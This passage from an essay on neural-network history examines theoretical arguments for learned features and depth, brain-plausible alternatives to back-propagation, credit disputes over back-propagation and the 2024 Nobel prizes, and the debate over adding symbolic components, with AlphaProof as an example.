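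In theory, the gap can be enormous. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, considers inputs that come in m blocks of m² on-off values. For each block there is an unknown rule, such as "the first value is on and the fifth is off", and the correct answer is yes if at least one block satisfies its rule. Any fixed set of features that can represent every function of this kind must contain at least

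2^(cm)

features, where c is a positive constant. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can learn any of these functions, with an expected error of at most ε, in a number of steps that grows no faster than

exp(C m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))

where C is another constant. For large m, the second number is far smaller. Earlier proofs of this sort held only for particular distributions of inputs, and this one holds for all of them.

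The network needs just one step of training on its hidden weights. Because of random noise in that step, a few hidden units are active for only a handful of the "yes" examples. After the step, each of these units counts the properties of a new input that none of those examples had. A low count suggests that the new input may satisfy the same rule. Training then changes only the output weights, as in the Mark I.

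The result holds only if the network's designer knows which inputs belong to which block, and it requires the fixed features to represent every function exactly while allowing the network some errors. The theorem also describes only how the bounds grow. If both constants were 1 and ε were 0.1, the trained network's bound would fall below the bound for fixed features only once m passed about 300 million.

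### Learning a hierarchical task

Barzilai's network has one hidden layer, so his theorem does not explain why several layers help. Parity illustrates both how depth can help and a problem with it. A network can compute parity by combining the inputs in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Bengio and colleagues point out that for d inputs this takes about log₂ d layers and a number of units proportional to d. A machine with a standard fixed kernel needs a number of examples that grows as 2^d. With 64 inputs, the network needs about six layers, while the kernel machine needs about 2⁶⁴ examples.

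But a network that can represent parity may still be unable to learn it. Barzilai notes that researchers strongly believe ordinary gradient training cannot learn parity efficiently when there are many inputs. The obstacle, which also makes Ivakhnenko's method fail, is that no pair of inputs alone gives any information about the answer. A hierarchy is easier to learn if its lower parts are already related to the final answer.

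Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, study artificial data with this property. Each label expands into a sequence of s symbols, each of those into s lower-level symbols, and so on through L levels. At every level, each symbol can be rewritten in m ways. The network is trained to predict the label from the bottom row and is not given the levels in between.

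Two sequences that stand for the same higher-level symbol are synonyms, and swapping them never changes the label. They therefore have the same statistical relation to the labels, so the first layer can learn to treat them alike. The second layer then receives a shorter sequence with one fewer level of hierarchy, and the process repeats.

Ren and colleagues prove that, for rules that meet some mild conditions, a network with L layers can learn the task from roughly m^L examples, where m is the number of ways to rewrite each symbol. Researchers conjectured in 2024 that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L), where s is the length of the sequence that replaces each symbol, but this has not been proved. If m is 4, s is 2 and L is 4, the deep network could learn from about 256 examples, while the shallow one would need about four billion.

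The proof covers a network whose layout matches the hierarchy and whose layers are trained one at a time, so it does not show that ordinary back-propagation through all the layers would succeed. In the main result, each layer contains fixed random features followed by trained weights. The network is in effect a stack of Rosenblatt's basic perceptrons, with a way to train each one from the labels.

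Other theoretical evidence for depth is less complete. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) cites 2025 work by Dandi and others as showing that deep networks can learn certain hierarchical functions from far fewer examples than any shallow model. Ren and colleagues, who include Dandi, more cautiously describe the guarantee for networks of any given depth as partial and conditional.

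### Could a brain learn this way?

Grossberg objected in 1987 that the brain has no plausible way to match backward connections to forward ones. This objection also applies to Rosenblatt's back-propagating error correction, but less strongly, because Rosenblatt's procedure used only the signs of the forward weights.

Back-propagation sends errors backward through the same weights the network uses in its forward pass. In 2015, Qianli Liao, Joel Leibo and Tomaso Poggio found that networks could often learn about as well when the backward weights matched the forward weights only in sign and had random sizes, as long as the signals were kept at a suitable scale.

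Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues went further, giving the backward connections fixed random weights that didn't have to match the forward ones. This method, feedback alignment, worked about as well as back-propagation on handwritten digits. It works because the forward weights adapt to the backward ones. Suppose a hidden unit's backward weight is positive. Whenever the output should have been higher, the unit receives a positive error signal and learns to be more active for that input. Its forward weight then tends to grow, because the weight change is the output error times the unit's activity, and in time it becomes positive too. But a 2018 study by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment did far worse than back-propagation on ImageNet.

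Another solution is to let the backward weights learn. John Kolen and Jordan Pollack pointed out in 1994 that the usual change to a forward weight depends only on the signals at its two ends, which a backward connection between the same two cells could also use. Let both weights receive the same change at every step, and let both decay by a small fraction λ. If w is the forward weight and b the backward one, then

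new (w − b) = (1 − λ) × old (w − b)

The shared changes cancel, and the difference shrinks toward zero. If λ is 0.01, less than 1% of the difference remains after 460 steps. Mohamed Akrout and colleagues showed in 2019 that this method performs nearly as well as back-propagation on ImageNet. The need for matching weights is therefore no longer a decisive objection in principle, although nobody has shown that the brain uses this method.

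A cell would also have to keep its error signal apart from its ordinary activity. One proposal is that the large nerve cells of the cortex receive sensory signals near the cell body and feedback at the far ends of their branches, or dendrites. Another does without a separate backward pass. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued in 2024 that the brain first settles into the activity that would have produced the right result, and only then changes its connections to make that activity more likely. The Boltzmann machine learned in a similar way while its correct output was held fixed.

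Direct evidence from animals is scarce. Trained image networks predict the responses of cells in the monkey's visual cortex fairly well, but two systems can arrive at similar features by different kinds of learning. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues ran a more direct test on mice, letting two groups of four or five cortical cells control the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded target, and activity in the other turned it away. As the mice learned, the researchers compared the signals in each cell's outer dendrites with those in its cell body. The difference carried information about errors and rewards, and its sign depended on which group the cell belonged to.

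This suggests that individual cells can receive teaching signals suited to their roles, whereas a single reward signal sent to the whole brain would be the same for every cell. Back-propagation requires such individual signals, but so do several of its rivals. The chosen cells also controlled the screen directly, which makes them more like Rosenblatt's R-units than his A-units. The experiment does not show whether a suitable error signal can reach cells several steps further back, where Rosenblatt needed one.

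## Credit and the two camps since 2012

After the ImageNet contest of 2012, neural networks brought their developers prizes, and people argued more about who deserved them. Much of the quarrel over back-propagation comes from treating it as one discovery. It took at least five achievements, and different people have the best claim to each:

| Achievement | Best claim | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
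| Using the chain rule backwards through many stages | Kelley (1960), Bryson (1961) | Dreyfus (1962), for a simpler derivation |
| An efficient algorithm for any pattern of connections | Linnainmaa (1970) | Ostrovskii and colleagues (1971) |
| Applying it to neural networks | Werbos (1974 or 1982) | Galushkin (1974), Parker (1985), LeCun (1985), Rumelhart and colleagues (1985) |
| Showing that hidden units learn useful features | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985–86) | Amari and Saito (1967–68) |
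| Getting other researchers to use it | The PDP group (1986) | Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, for the revival after 2000 |

Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, similarly distinguishes priority (having the idea first) from paternity (being the person later researchers got it from). Liu credits Linnainmaa with priority only, Rumelhart with paternity only, and Werbos with both. Crediting Werbos with paternity seems generous, because Rumelhart did not hear of him until well after 1986, and most newcomers to the field seem to have learned the method from the PDP group.

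### Schmidhuber's case for the precursors

Jürgen Schmidhuber has campaigned for years against the usual account. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* quotes the principle he set out in 2015, that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it, and that anyone who learns they have reinvented something must say so.

Schmidhuber makes his fullest case in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022, revised 2025). He rejects the claim that back-propagation is just Leibniz's chain rule, arguing that there are many inefficient ways to apply the rule to a large network and that Linnainmaa was the first to publish the efficient one. He credits Ivakhnenko and Lapa with the first working method for training networks with many hidden layers, in 1965.

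Schmidhuber makes a different claim for Amari, who in 1967 proposed training all the layers of a deep network together by gradient descent. Amari and his student Saito trained a five-layer network with two adjustable layers to distinguish classes that are not linearly separable. Schmidhuber says this network learned useful internal representations about two decades before the PDP group's networks did.

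Linnainmaa's claim to the algorithm is secure. Ivakhnenko's claim is strong if "deep learning" means any successful training of many layers, but his method chose each layer separately and sent no errors back. Amari's claim is the most interesting, because it bears on the achievement for which Hinton takes credit. A network can separate classes that are not linearly separable only if its hidden units help. But Schmidhuber concedes that back-propagation is generally more efficient than Amari's method, and he does not say what Amari's hidden units detected. Rumelhart and colleagues examined the hidden units in their own networks and showed, for example, that one had come to represent a person's generation.

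Schmidhuber also has a stake in the outcome. He mentions the complaint that he is "part of history not a historian", and replies that he knows more of the history than most people who have tried to summarise it. Some of his recent claims credit his own group. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) gives a timeline for the shortcut connections that Kaiming He and colleagues made famous in 2015. In his longer history, Schmidhuber calls their network a variant of the Highway Net, which his group introduced seven months earlier.

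akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, lists further claims of this kind, which trace today's language models back to work that Schmidhuber and his student Hochreiter did in 1991. akmaier wants to revisit that work without "erasing the decades" that made it succeed at a large scale.

### What Werbos had in 1974

Werbos dates his discovery to about 1971, but the case for him usually rests on his 1974 thesis. Even Schmidhuber has described that thesis in different ways. His *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014) credits it with "some preliminary, NN-specific discussion" (NN means neural network). The 2022 version of his long history, *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, says that Werbos proposed the method for neural networks in 1982, extending ideas in the thesis. The 2025 revision also dates the proposal to 1982 and says it was "not yet in his 1974 thesis, as is sometimes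 claimed".

Stephen Grossberg disagrees. In a message that Marcus quotes in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Grossberg gives Werbos priority because he developed back-propagation "into its modern form" in his thesis and worked out computational examples. Grossberg thinks Werbos failed "to market his work" well.

Both men have a point. The thesis contains the efficient backward calculation, but Werbos applied it to a model of nationalism, not to a neural network. The thesis supports his claim to the method, and the 1982 paper is better evidence that he applied it to neural networks. His 20-page paper of about 1972 on multilayer perceptrons would settle the matter in his favour, but the evidence for it is his own recollection.

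### Hinton's claim

Hinton agrees that he did not invent back-propagation. After Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique of the announcement, which had credited Hinton with the invention. According to Synced, Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the group had failed to cite them because it did not know the history. He claimed only to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said this demonstration made it popular. He thought it was a rare case of an academic feeling that he had "got too much credit for something".

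*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes him on why this mattered. He was most excited that the network learned a list of features for each word. He said psychologists saw an algorithm that could learn representations as a big breakthrough.

The finding that back-propagation produces meaningful features can reasonably be called a discovery. People had the algorithm in 1970 without knowing that it would do this, and Minsky knew of it and thought it useless. Only experiments could show that he was wrong. But both 1986 accounts have three authors, so Hinton claims a lot of credit for himself when he says he was "the person" who showed it.

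### The Turing Award and the Nobel Prize

In March 2019, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the 2018 Turing Award, worth $1 million, to Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. ACM (2019) says that Hinton and his co-authors "demonstrated" that back-propagation lets networks discover their own internal representations, and that LeCun proposed "an early version" of the algorithm. Neither statement means that they invented it first. The award also recognised the three for continuing to work on neural networks when few others did. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that people thought he was "just completely crazy".

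ACM was less careful about the earlier history. It wrote in its announcement that the use of neural networks to recognise patterns "had been introduced in the 1980s", although the Mark I recognised letters around 1960. Schmidhuber cites this sentence as an example of the misleading history he wants to correct. ACM also calls LeCun the first to train a convolutional network, one with shared feature detectors like Fukushima's, on images of handwritten digits. Schmidhuber points to Wei Zhang and colleagues in Japan, who in 1988 used back-propagation to train such a network to recognise characters.

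The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hopfield and Hinton "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The citation does not mention back-propagation, although Marcus thought it seemed to credit Hinton with inventing the method. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) says that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented a scheme" that others had applied to related problems, and cites Werbos's 1982 paper and Linnainmaa's thesis. It adds that, "more importantly", they showed that networks with a hidden layer could learn tasks known to be unsolvable without one. Hinton ranks the two achievements in much the same way.

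The link to physics is harder to defend. It depends on Hopfield's energy function and the Boltzmann machine, which the committee admits was at first of limited practical use. Four months before the prize, Hinton called Boltzmann machines "a great idea that never worked that well" in an interview for a history project at the University of Edinburgh (Galanos and Hinton, 2024). The committee gives more weight to the restricted version that Hinton used for pretraining in 2006, but researchers soon found they could do without pretraining.

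Grossberg objected that Hopfield and Hinton had won the Nobel Prize for models they did not discover. He wrote that Amari, Werbos and Parker had all developed back-propagation before 1986. He also claimed priority over Hopfield, because he had published the equations of Hopfield's 1984 model between 1967 and 1972. But the Nobel committee had not said that Hinton discovered back-propagation, and it gave most weight to Hopfield's 1982 network of on-off units, treating the 1984 model as an extension of it. Grossberg was also late to support Werbos, who says Grossberg told him in the 1970s that his work was either old or wrong.

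The complaint about omissions is stronger. The committee cites Amari only for his work on networks with feedback and does not mention Ivakhnenko. In a post that AkimfromParis copied to Hugging Face, Schmidhuber called the award a prize for plagiarism. Plagiarism usually implies knowing theft, and to show that, he would need evidence that the winners had known the earlier work. But in his long written history he also uses the word for unintentional cases, and under his own rule the real offence is failing to correct the record afterwards.

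Fortune (2024) ran a commentary arguing that being first with an idea matters less than refining it, scaling it up and carrying it out well. By that standard, most of the credit would go to the engineers who made large networks work after 2010, so the argument would do little for Hinton's 1986 claim.

### Was Rosenblatt the father of deep learning?

Some people call Rosenblatt the father of deep learning. Charles Tappert argued in *Who Is the Father of Deep Learning?* (2019) that Rosenblatt had developed and explored all the basic ingredients of today's systems. Liu does not call him that but makes a similar case based on *Principles of Neurodynamics*. The book describes units with continuous outputs, connections within a layer and back to earlier layers, connections that skip a layer, and networks that learn to associate images with sounds. Liu credits Rosenblatt with inventing recurrent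 networks and residual connections, among other things.

Similar wiring alone does not establish some of these claims. The shortcut connections introduced by Kaiming He and colleagues mattered because they let an error signal pass back through many layers almost unchanged, but Rosenblatt had no gradient to pass back. Liu, who admires Rosenblatt, is astonished that he never used gradient descent, even on a single layer, as Widrow and Hoff did.

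Schmidhuber says that Rosenblatt's multi-layer perceptrons were "not yet deep learning" because they trained only the last layer. This common objection holds for the Mark I but not for all of Rosenblatt's work, since Kesler's simulations trained the connections into the A-units and sometimes performed better as a result. But the evidence was thin, and Rosenblatt himself came to doubt the approach. The Nobel committee understates what his three-layer system could do when it gives exclusive-or as an example of a problem the system could not handle, since a perceptron with suitable A-units can compute it.

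Schmidhuber also argues that the perceptron was less original than it looked. Around 1800, Gauss and Legendre were already fitting weighted sums to data by least squares, which is mathematically the same as training a network with no hidden units and no threshold. He says Rosenblatt added a threshold. He leaves out the A-units, and the question of how to train them did not arise in Gauss's work.

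Hinton read Rosenblatt's book as a student at Edinburgh in the early 1970s and thinks people have criticised Rosenblatt unfairly. He believes that Rosenblatt understood the limits of a single trainable layer well, and that the random layer in front of it made little difference to what the machine could do. Rosenblatt has a strong claim to have founded the line of research, since he named the problem of training hidden units, built networks in which it mattered and proposed a solution, but he has only a weak claim to the methods that made deep learning work.

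### The citation record

The prizes also changed the standing of the two camps. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, tried to measure the balance between them. In February 2018, they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They classed 106,278 publications as connectionist, based on terms such as "deep learning", "perceptron" and "Boltzmann machine", and 65,522 as symbolic, based on terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp". They then compared the number of cited publications in each set over time, adjusting for the growth of the whole database.

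They also mapped the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", linking authors who were often cited together. A clustering program split the map into two groups. In their account, the symbolic side long "mocked and ostracized" the connectionists, who then used large amounts of data and computing power to revive the learning machines of the cybernetic era under the name of AI.

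The connectionist set was about 1.6 times as large as the symbolic one, but the numbers depend on the search terms. The symbolic terms include "minimax", which is also used in statistics, and "lisp", which is also a speech defect, so some of the symbolic publications probably have nothing to do with AI. The connectionist terms include "artificial neural network" but not "neural network" alone, so the search could have missed many older papers. It would also count an engineer who used a network to predict the strength of concrete as a connectionist, even if the engineer had no view about the mind.

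Two clusters of authors are consistent with two separate communities, but they do not show that the communities were hostile, because specialists in unrelated tasks would also seldom be cited together. The data end in early 2018, before large language models became well known.

### The case for adding symbols

Few people now argue for building AI from symbols alone. The current debate is about whether neural networks need symbolic parts. The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known people who say they do, wrote in October 2024 that large language models had given "no robust solution to solving any particular problem with great reliability".

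Marcus's preferred example was AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Marcus points out that AlphaFold places a specially designed neural network inside much conventional software for searching and combining information. He calls the award the first Nobel Prize for "Neurosymbolic AI", meaning systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. That stretches the term, because looking up related proteins in a database, though useful, is far from the symbolic reasoning that Newell or Fodor had in mind.

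A better argument comes from long chains of steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave language models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models' accuracy collapsed, even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle.

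Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it completes the whole sequence only about 36% of the time. With 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it would almost never succeed. An ordinary program applies the same rule at every step and doesn't have this problem.

Critics replied that the test measured the ability to write out long lists of moves more than reasoning, since the models could write a short program that solved the larger puzzles. This is a fair criticism of the title. It also partly supports Marcus, because a model that writes a program uses a symbolic system for the repetitive work. But nobody had to design that combination into the network, and the experiment used models from early 2025.

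### Symbol-like behaviour from training

Hinton had met a version of the argument for symbols half a century earlier. Other students at Edinburgh told him that neural networks could never be intelligent because they could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself and later resumes where it left off. He built a network that could do this by storing the state of an interrupted task in temporary connection strengths and restoring it afterwards. To draw a capital I, for example, the network first drew a T, then returned to the I and added the bottom stroke. He presented this in 1973 and thinks nobody in the audience understood it.

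It showed that a network can carry out a symbolic operation, but he had to specify what every group of units did at every step, because nobody knew how to train hidden units. The experiments on systematic generalisation have since shown that training can produce some of this behaviour. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind it.

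They gave language models short patterns of arbitrary words. After examples such as "lake, tree, lake", a model that sees "phone, door" should continue with "phone". The rule is that the third item repeats the first, whatever the items are. They found three steps:

1. In early layers, some units represent each word by its role in the pattern, such as "same as the first", largely ignoring which word it is.
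2. In middle layers, others use the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, others look up the word that has this role in the current case.

The researchers tested each step by copying activity from one prompt into another and checking whether the model's answer changed as predicted. The mechanism they tested is close to the variable that Pinker and Prince said the past-tense network lacked, and no programmer built it in. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network had learned to implement a symbol system, which their argument allowed for.

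The design of the network helped, however. These models are transformers, which have a built-in operation for measuring how similar two patterns of activity are. Hinton suggests that Minsky and Papert chose an unlucky way to present exclusive-or. If they had pointed out instead that a single threshold unit cannot tell whether two inputs are the same, he thinks people might have seen sooner that networks would benefit from an operation that compares things.

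### Computer-checked proofs

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the two approaches. Thomas Hubert and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A neural network proposes the steps of a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When Lean verifies a finished proof, training makes the network more likely to propose similar steps. After practising on millions of problems, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. By 2026, AI systems were also producing computer-checked proofs for open research problems.

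A proof checker such as Lean is a symbolic program in the classic sense. It accepts a line only if a fixed rule allows it. For example, it accepts "Q" after "P" and "if P then Q", for any statements P and Q. In the 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had to find the proofs as well. Now a neural network can do the searching, and a wrong guess wastes only time because the checker rejects anything that does not follow.

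The checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A mathematician still has to make sure that this statement means what everyone thinks it means. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof started work on them.

This supports Marcus's view that symbolic programs can supply reliability that networks lack. It goes against any suggestion that networks can only recognise patterns and cannot find long, original arguments. It also shows that the symbolic part can be a program separate from the network.

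A checker examines only the finished proof, so its approval doesn't show how the network reasoned. It would accept the same lines from a network that applied abstract rules, one that relied on analogies with thousands of earlier proofs, or a program that tried every possibility. Defenders of the language of thought can say that a model which writes out its steps and reads them back is using the text as its symbol system, while connectionists can say that it learned to write those steps by adjusting weights. To find out what happens inside the network, researchers would have to intervene in its activity while it works on a proof, as Yang and colleagues did with patterns of three words.
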